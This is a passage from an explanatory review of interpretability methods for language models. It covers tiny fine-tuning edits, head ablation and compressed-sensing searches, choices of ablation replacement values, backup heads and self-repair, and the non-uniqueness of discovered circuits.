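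The 13 numbers don't suggest a location because they are shared across matrices. LoRA methods usually adapt seven matrices in each layer, and this model has 28 layers, so there are 196 matrices to adapt, about 15 for each trained number. Together the layers hold about 6.5 billion weights. This may be one of the smallest edits anyone has made to a language model by number of values trained, but it is also one of the most widely spread. The 13 numbers also contain only 208 bits, fewer than it takes to specify 48 heads.

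The model scored higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on worked solutions: 91% against 83% with 13 numbers, and 95% against 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to fit every word of a solution, relevant or not, whereas a reward gives at most one bit per attempt, about whether the answer was right. A very small edit might have room for the information in the rewards but not for the information in the worked solutions.

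In Sehanobish and Lovering's reinforcement learning experiments, training a few randomly picked entries of a LoRA barely helped. This is compatible with TinyLoRA's result if reinforcement learning needs to train only a few numbers but is sensitive to which parts of the model they affect. TinyLoRA's numbers affect the whole model, so they almost certainly affect the right parts.

#### How large was the gain?

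The paper gives two GSM8K scores for the 7B model before Morris and colleagues trained it. The text uses 76%, so the gain from training 13 numbers is 15 points. A table of runs trained on harder problems uses 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raises the score to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports it for the base model, not the Instruct version they trained.

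The model's developers give a third figure. In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the untrained Instruct model scores 91.6%. The same thing happens with the 3B model and with MATH, a harder set of problems:

| Model and test | Untrained, in Morris and colleagues' table | 13 numbers trained (16 for 3B) | All weights trained | Untrained, in the Qwen report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
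| 7B, MATH | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 76.0 | 80.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| 3B, MATH | 55.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 65.9 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Morris and colleagues tested on 500 of the MATH problems, the prompts and scoring may differ, and the 7B figures for training all the weights also come from Zeng and colleagues' base model. Still, with the developers' own set-up, the untrained models did about as well as the ones with 13 or 16 trained numbers, or better. A better prompt might therefore have achieved much of what the small edits did.

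Part of the gain may come from better formatting. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) describes a small Qwen maths model that often failed to end with a final answer in the required box. Reinforcement learning raised its score partly by correcting this. Gan and Isola also attribute part of the gains from their random changes to formatting. Formatting is less likely to explain the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training, because both started from 76% and the supervised training examples also include the format.

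### Small edits and skills the model already has

Machine-learning researchers had studied how few numbers a task needs well before TinyLoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured a task's intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of trained values that is enough to learn it. They trained d numbers and used a fixed random projection, P, to turn them into a change to all D of the model's weights:

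θ = θ₀ + P(v)

Here θ₀ is the original weights and v is the list of d trained numbers. The goal was to find the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from training every weight. If full training scored 85%, for example, the target score was 76.5%.

Training about 200 numbers was enough to teach RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed about 900. Across a wider range of models, larger ones generally needed fewer, and the number also fell as pretraining went on.

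The target is easier to reach than it sounds, because it is 90% of the score, not 90% of the improvement. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in that dataset mean the same thing, so a model that always outputs "yes" already scores most of the way to the target. The result is still a problem for the argument from smallness, because the edit needed very few numbers but the random projection spread it over the whole model.

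*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result with parameters picked at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

The usual explanation is that these edits draw out skills the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights and that training mainly changes the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer. *Bits That Count* supports the general idea by measuring how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Drawing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes one example was enough.

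*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning changed the model's preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and that the new choice was almost always among the original model's top five. Making only those substitutions reproduced the trained model's accuracy, while substituting random plausible tokens didn't help.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter model that stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the original even when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, the original should have caught up. But that experiment trained all the weights, and 13 numbers seem too few to contain a new mathematical skill.

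If a model can perform a skill after training only a few values, that is decent evidence that it already had the skill, but it doesn't show where the skill is located. The number of values needed also depends on the model's earlier training. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained values as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. A researcher who overlooked this possibility might conclude that mathematics is more localised in Qwen.

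A small edit that produces a behaviour may not be the only one that can. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, froze a model and trained one fixed vector for each edited layer so that the model would imitate a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, this recovered over 85% of the gain from that training. They then trained a second set of vectors at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on. Eight sets worked at the same layers, though the first worked best. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone.

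### A curve that would be informative

A single success at 16 heads shows the effect for only one set size. To see how the effect grows with the number of heads, a researcher could edit the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads in the ranking, edit many random sets of each size, and score every edited model on held-out questions.

If editing one or two selected heads works well, while random sets need 16 or 32 heads to match the effect, the selected heads are unusually good places to edit. The evidence is stronger if random sets never match it, even when they include half of the unselected heads. If selected and random sets work equally well at each size and improve together as heads are added, the selected heads are not special for that kind of edit. If both already have the maximum effect at the smallest size tested, the experiment used too many heads or too flexible an edit to show whether the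 selected heads are better.

*FISH-Tuning* (2025) plots such a curve for individual weights. It ranks the weights by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each one, and trains smaller and smaller shares of them on GSM8K. As the share fell, the score dropped sharply when the weights were chosen at random but hardly changed when they were chosen by Fisher information.

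Part of that gap arose because the selected weights learned faster. When only 1% of the weights were trainable, the selected ones had nearly finished improving after one pass through the data, while the random ones took about seven. The training behind the curve stopped after four passes. The selected weights were still significantly better after ten, so their advantage was real, but stopping early exaggerates it. Random heads may also need more training than selected ones.

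The kind of edit also has to stay the same along the curve, because it can change which places seem good to edit. Cai, Cao and colleagues found that fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but badly near the output, whereas LoRA worked at every depth they tried. Letting the vector's strength vary by token improved the results at all four late layers tested. Someone who used only fixed vectors might have concluded that the late layers have little to do with reasoning.

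Wang and Veitch's 5-in-24 result for single heads gives a prediction for larger random sets. If a set works exactly when it contains a head that works alone, the share of successful sets should be about 21%, 37%, 61%, 85% and 98% for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads. A steeper rise would mean that heads which fail alone can succeed together, and a flatter rise would mean that training often misses good edits in larger sets. However, 24 draws are too few for a precise prediction. With 100 single heads and the same success rate, the confidence interval for that rate would narrow from 9–40% to about 14–30%.

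Wang and Veitch tested random heads one at a time and in sets of 16, but they report results for the selected heads only as a set of 16. Training an edit at each selected head alone would show whether the probes help find better heads to edit. If the edit worked at 14 of the 16, compared with 5 of 24 random heads, the probes would have helped. If it worked at only three or four, the selected heads would look no different from random ones.

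## What removing heads adds

Trained edits often work at random heads, partly because an edit can write a useful signal into a head that doesn't normally carry one. Removing a head mostly takes signal away, so it tests whether the model needs that head to produce the behaviour, while steering tests whether the behaviour can be controlled through it.

Removal can also give a larger likelihood ratio than steering, because removing random heads usually does little. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, fell by 6 points on average, and no other test fell by more than 3. Zeroing five heads that their search had selected cost 41 points. Such a large drop is strong evidence that the selected heads matter more than most. (A small drop is harder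 to interpret, because later parts of the model may make up for the missing heads.)

Steering a model and removing its heads can give different results even when researchers target the same behaviour with both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make models talk like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Broca's aphasia breaks up grammar, while Wernicke's leaves speech fluent but incoherent. The researchers removed heads until a classifier labelled the model's answer to a single prompt, such as a request to retell Cinderella, as the intended type of aphasia. They also steered intact models with the average difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts.

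On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, but in only 1 of 139 answers from the same models with heads removed. Removing heads still damaged the models' language in general. The sets of heads chosen for the two types also overlapped, typically by 54% of the smaller set. So the models needed these heads for normal language, but it would be wrong to call them "Broca heads" or "Wernicke heads".

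### Showing that the damage is specific

To show that some heads matter specifically to maths, a researcher needs three results. Removing those heads should hurt performance on maths, it should not hurt performance on other tasks, and removing a different set of heads should hurt performance on another task but not on maths. Neuropsychologists call the first two results a single dissociation and all three a double dissociation.

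Removing heads can hurt one task more than another just because that task is more fragile. Suppose a maths problem takes five steps and a general-knowledge question takes one. If mild, general damage lowers the success rate of every step from 95% to 85%, accuracy falls from 77% to 44% on the maths problems but only from 95% to 85% on the knowledge questions. The removed heads would then look specific to maths, even though the damage was general. Finding other heads whose removal hurts general knowledge but spares maths would show that fragility isn't the whole explanation.

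In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made all of these comparisons for MLP neurons, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and measured the effect on every other task. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern held in both directions for all four domains, but was weaker for social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%).

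Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less specificity when they removed whole heads and MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing the task's own circuit did more damage than removing the same number and kind of parts at random, so the circuits passed a test of necessity. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The damage differed by an average of only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they found the circuits. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific.

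The attention heads may not be the cause of this, because the circuits for different tasks shared mostly MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up about 4% of the parts in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of the parts in a circuit, and removing a whole block can harm performance on almost any task. A researcher who tests heads and MLP blocks together could therefore miss heads that are specific to one task.

The model also has to be able to do the comparison task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 got every arithmetic question wrong even with all its heads intact. Its accuracy couldn't fall, so removing any set of heads would have seemed to leave arithmetic unharmed. Removing the copying heads did harm arithmetic, but this showed only in the probability GPT-2 gave to the right answer, which could still fall. In a larger rerun, the heads' extra effect on copying shrank from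 0.139 to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

### Finding important heads with random removals

Bair and colleagues wanted to find the five heads whose removal does the most damage to a task. In a model with 1,024 heads, a greedy search takes five rounds of 1,024 evaluations, or 5,120. They instead remove random groups of heads and then infer which heads were responsible for the damage, which can take as few as 100 evaluations. Their method is based on compressed sensing, a way of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

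1. Draw random groups of heads, such as 100 groups of about 20, so that each head appears in roughly the same number of groups.
2. Zero one group at a time and measure the model's accuracy on 100 questions.
3. Estimate each head's effect by fitting y = Φx + noise.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative estimates.

Here y lists the measured accuracies, and Φ is a table of zeros and ones that records which heads were off in each evaluation. The unknown x lists how much accuracy changes when each head is removed. (The fit also includes β₀, the accuracy with no heads removed.) With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements, infinitely many values of x fit the data perfectly. Lasso, a form of regression, chooses among them by minimising

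(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Φᵢx)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of evaluations and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term penalises every non-zero effect, so most of the estimates end up at exactly zero. In theory, recovering k important heads out of N takes a number of measurements proportional to k log(N/k). For five heads out of 1,024 that is about 27, multiplied by an unknown constant.

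The table shows what happened when Bair and colleagues zeroed the five selected heads. The last column is the average change on four general tests of knowledge and language.

| Model | Task | Score before | Change on the task | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths (GSM8K) | 78.5 | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths (GSM8K) | 82.6 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding (MBPP) | 58.4 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
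| Qwen-2.5-3B | Coding (MBPP) | 53.6 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swearing on request | 100.0 | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | 65.5 | −18.3 | −2.7 |

The maths heads also matter outside the dataset used to find them. Zeroing the heads found with GSM8K cut Llama's score on a set of plain arithmetic questions by 60.2 points. The model doesn't have to write out its working for these questions, so the long answers GSM8K needs can't be the only reason the heads matter.

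This is good evidence of necessity and of a single dissociation. The evidence for a double dissociation is thinner, because the per-dataset tables omit maths scores with the coding heads removed and coding scores with the maths heads removed. Bair and colleagues also left out "universal heads", which affected many tasks at once. Zeroing one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut maths scores by 81 points, coding by 63 and the general tests by 38. Leaving out these heads makes sense when looking for specialised ones, but it makes the remaining heads look more specific as a group than the full set the search returned.

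In smaller models, some heads seemed to be tied more to a test's format than to its subject. Zeroing a single head in Llama-3.2-3B cut accuracy to about chance on both WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a similar test of general knowledge, but hardly affected maths or coding. With only the WMDP result, a researcher might have concluded that zeroing this head was a way to remove dangerous knowledge.

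Bair and colleagues call the selected heads "necessary, but not sufficient". When they kept those heads and zeroed most of the others, the model did badly, so the five heads are not a self-contained maths circuit. This is unsurprising, since a model also needs to read the question and write an answer.

### Are the effects sparse and additive?

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much to a task. This assumption seems to hold for maths in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing two heads lowered the score by 35 points, but not for hazardous knowledge in the same model, where no search method found a set of heads whose removal substantially reduced performance. Lasso returns a short list of heads whether or not the assumption holds, so only the removal test can show whether those heads matter to the task.

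It also assumes additivity, meaning that removing several heads lowers the score by the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. This is probably false for the two main maths heads. Removing the top-ranked head alone lowered the score by 28.1 points. The greedy search starts with the most damaging single head and seems to have started with the other one, so removing that head alone should lower the score by about as much. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower the score by around 56 points instead of 35.

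Bair and colleagues mention a possible explanation from earlier work, which found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing either head leaves the model without a number it needs to add correctly, so removing the other as well does little extra harm. Lasso can handle this because both heads still look important.

A search that removes random groups of heads would do much worse if either of two heads could do a job alone, because only removing both at once would have any effect. When each group contains 2% of the heads, a given pair falls in the same group about once in 2,500 evaluations, so a search with 100 evaluations would almost certainly miss it.

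With 100 groups of that size, the search also removes each head only twice, each time along with about 20 others, so only heads with large effects can stand out. The top five heads from 100 evaluations included, on average, only a third of the five most damaging heads from a one-at-a-time search. With 300 evaluations, the share rose to about half. Bair and colleagues argue that the disagreement matters little because two heads cause most of the damage. That is fair if the aim is to damage the model's maths, but not if it is to list the maths heads.

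The saving in computation is also smaller for a new task. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of groups and three group sizes, then keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when removed. If new groups are drawn for each combination, this takes 1,800 evaluations. Removing every head once takes only 1,024. In their comparison on GSM8K, removing the five most damaging heads from this simpler search lowered accuracy by 47.9 points, compared with 48.4 for their method.

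### Heads whose removal helps

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They removed each head in turn, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of them. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

Removing the heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5%. This gain is far too large to be noise, and it gives the removed heads a negative necessity score (1 − 83.5/70.4 = −0.19). Accuracy rose for all twelve pairs of model and task, but nine of the gains were under 3 points, and some of those could be noise. The smallest coding gain, for example, was eight extra problems out of 500.

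*Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that facilitate a task, those that interfere with it and those that are irrelevant to it. This classification does not explain why training would produce a head that interferes.

Nguyen and colleagues offer one possible explanation, using a toy model with three heads that learns two tasks. The inputs U, V and W are each 1 or −1:

- In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is bV. It should ignore U.
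- In task B, the model sees U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

The toy model has to give U the same weight in both tasks. The right weight is 0 for task A and a for task B, so the best compromise is a/2. If a is 2, that weight is 1, and the average squared error is 1 on each task.

The compromise fixes the total weight on U but not which heads supply it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if training starts from very small random weights, a single head ends up supplying nearly all the weight for each input. Each head is equally likely to be the one that does so, so the chance that the head with U has neither V nor W is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In that case, removing the head with U lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. So a head can interfere with one task even when training has found the best overall compromise.

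Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this happened in SmolLM3. If it did, removing the heads that interfere with arithmetic should make the model worse at something else. They report each removal's effect only on the task they were trying to improve, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Damage does not reveal what a head computes

In the toy model, the head with U adds U to the answer on every input. A researcher who tested only task A would call the head interfering, and one who tested only task B would call it essential, but neither label describes what it computes.

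*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) demonstrated the problem on a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, and removed transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

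Some transistors were necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and others only for *Space Invaders*, which is a double dissociation. But none of them is specialised for a game. They do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happen to be needed to start one game and not another. Jonas and Kording warn that such results probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

If removing a head damages maths specifically, the model's maths depends on that head, but what the head does may be much narrower or more general than "maths". The evidence that Llama's two main maths heads fetch the numbers in a sum came from studying what they attend to, which a drop in accuracy can't show.

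### What goes in the head's place

A researcher has to replace a head's output before the model combines it with the others. Setting o_h to zero at that point removes only that head. But many implementations of attention return only the sum of all the heads' contributions, and zeroing a slice of that sum removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports finding this mistake in existing code. On a copying task, the wrong and right versions each picked five heads as important, and no head was on both lists.

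The choice of replacement value can also reverse a conclusion, as Yavuz (2026) found in the first study of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by how much zeroing them reduced the answer margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong options. He then tried other replacements:

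| Edit | Fall in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected neurons | 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons | About 0 |
| Set the selected neurons to their average on other capital questions | About 0 |
| Set them to their values on another capital question | About 0 |

The explanation is easier to see if we split a part's activation into two pieces, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

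activation = average + variation with the input

Zeroing an activation removes both its average value and its variation around that average. Replacing it with the average removes only the variation, and resampling replaces the variation with that from another input. The selected neurons had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so taking a value from another question changed them by about 5%, whereas zeroing changed them by 100%.

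So zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no sign that this signal had anything to do with Paris. It might be an offset that the model needs for many kinds of text, or it might encode something like "answer with a letter", which would stay constant because every prompt had the same format. Using values from a different kind of prompt could help tell these two possibilities apart.

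The group had passed several other tests. Zeroing the same neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly. Someone who had only zeroed them might well have announced the discovery of "capital-city neurons". (In Yavuz's second study, on questions that take two steps of reasoning, values from other questions did disrupt the answers.)

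Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. The replacement can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they train a constant replacement value to do the least harm. They compared this method with the usual ones for each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small, on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as resampling. The best constant carries no information about the input either, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

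Setting a part to zero and setting it to its average have similar effects when that average is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from the two methods. In five models with averages near zero, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, it was 0.541.

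Replacing a head's output with its average isn't always more informative than setting it to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that averaging lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers applied it to heads linked to reasoning or to a comparison set. They went back to zeroing, and treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

Bair and colleagues' maths heads did better on this check than Yavuz's neurons. Replacing the five heads' outputs with their averages cut Llama's GSM8K score by 36.3 points, while zeroing them cut it by 40.6. So most of the damage came from losing the part of the outputs that varies with the input. That part could contain the numbers in a particular problem, or just an indication that the text is about maths. Swapping in outputs from other maths problems would help separate the two, because it would change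 the numbers but keep the indication that the text is about maths.

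## When several sets of parts can do the same work

Suppose heads A and B both carry the name a model needs for its answer, and either one is enough. Removing only one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the name, so a researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one when both are missing does not fix it.

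| Heads working | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Right answer | Right answer |
| A only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| B only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Neither | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

Removing a part starts with all the parts working, and restoring one starts with all of them disabled. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal finds all the parts when a behaviour needs every one of them (an AND), but not when any one is enough (an OR). Restoring does the reverse. Both methods find parts whose contributions add up.

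Most automated searches for circuits work by removing parts that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. If two heads can do the same work, the search removes whichever it tests first, because the other is still there, and then has to keep the other.

### Backup heads and three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an OR in GPT-2 Small, meaning several sets of parts that can do the same work. They gave the model sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just after "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

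The researchers found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. But removing all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers picked out the eight with the most influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four hadn't, and one of them had mainly copied the wrong name.

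A circuit that leaves out the backups can match the model's normal performance and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference, and F(C) is that difference when only circuit C is working.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** the two stay close after the same parts, K, are missing from both, so F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K) for every choice of K within the circuit.
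- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v makes a large difference once K has gone.

In the OR example, a circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because if A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly through B. A circuit containing both heads is complete and minimal. Removing A alone has no effect, but the minimality test allows the researcher to remove B first, and removing A then makes the circuit fail.

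The full circuit had 26 heads and reached 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler version without the backups came within 3% of the model, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete account. The 26-head circuit seemed complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something important. Nobody can rule out such gaps by checking every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

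### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

One study removed one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is removed. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also takes an input away from later layers. For attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

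These changes were of two kinds. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, which resembles a backup. In other cases, late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the change was of this second kind, so the score recovered without any other layer taking over layer 23's function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

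self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head made the model more confident in the right token.

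Perhaps 30% of this repair involved no other head or MLP at all. Before producing its output, a model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ is the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

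If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the rescaling adds 0.2 and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A researcher looking for a backup head to explain the difference wouldn't find one.

Layers also counteract each other when no part has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added. The cancellation also grew or shrank with the size of the earlier layer's addition.

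Removing a part would therefore also remove some of the correction to its output, which would look like self-repair. This can't explain every case, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

Measuring both a head's direct effect and its total effect helps distinguish an unimportant head from one that other parts of the model compensate for when it is removed. A head with a large direct effect and a small total effect contributes to the answer in normal use, even though removing it changes the answer little.

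### Counting every explanation of a small network

Testing every possible circuit is impossible in practice for a language model, but it can be done for a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

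Each of those circuits also had several possible interpretations. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers looked for every consistent way to match neurons to logical steps like these, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

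Across many networks trained on simple logic functions, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, although some are probably near-duplicates, because a working circuit can be counted again with a useless connection added.

Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations per function, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternatives for each task than its size suggests. This is speculative, and the experiments on language models still found many circuits for a single task.

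### Different circuits in the same language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose between the two names with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100%. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would have shared about 46. Results on other common test tasks were similar.

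They also showed that the order of the search matters. ACDC, a widely used method, removes connections one after another and keeps those whose removal changes the output. When they changed only the order in which ACDC went through the heads within each layer, it found different circuits for the same task. An OR would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that there is one.

Chen and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt their conclusion that several mechanisms are active in normal operation and that these circuits aren't backups used only after a failure. Removing the smaller circuit from the model cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the larger circuit's connections remained. So the larger circuit can't simply take over, either because it needs the connections the two share or because the rest of the model interferes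 with it.

Running a circuit in isolation also shows only what it can do, which may not be what it does in the intact model. The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Yet Wang and colleagues had found that the same head makes the right name less likely in the intact model.

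A likely explanation is that the isolated head receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it attends to all the words equally. It lowers the score of every name it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally makes the right answer less likely.

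The same three connections show how badly one-at-a-time removal can mislead. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. (It is hard to see why, since the connections form a chain and one cut should be enough to break it.)

#### One mechanism or many?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that, at least for copying, circuits with different connections are partial versions of the same mechanism. In their task, a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied how common the words were and ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

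In the largest model, two circuits for equally common words shared on average only 39% of the connections found in either. Yet circuits scored almost the same on a new sample of words as on the sample used to find them. Connections selected only for rare words, for example, helped nearly as much with other words. The researchers then tested a core of connections selected in all five conditions and a larger core of those selected in at least three. The smaller core was less accurate than the full circuits, but in every model except the smallest, the larger core made up at least 99% of the difference.

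The stricter core did much worse, reaching only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. This affects how to interpret Chen and colleagues' finding that 20 circuits for the names task had just 11 connections in common. Such a small overlap is compatible with a large shared core. If each search independently selects an important connection 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 select it is only 12% (0.9²⁰).

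Mahale (2026) disputes that different circuits are interchangeable in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale varied seven choices that researchers make when searching for a circuit, including the replacement value and the measure of success, and obtained circuits for GPT-2 Small's names task from 7,561 combinations. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located. The most common statement was that it is in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is in the late layers. Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, but even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to statements that named different parts of the model.

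To see whether the circuits behaved alike, Mahale checked whether they got the same prompts right. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right half the time will agree on about half the prompts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The result was 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

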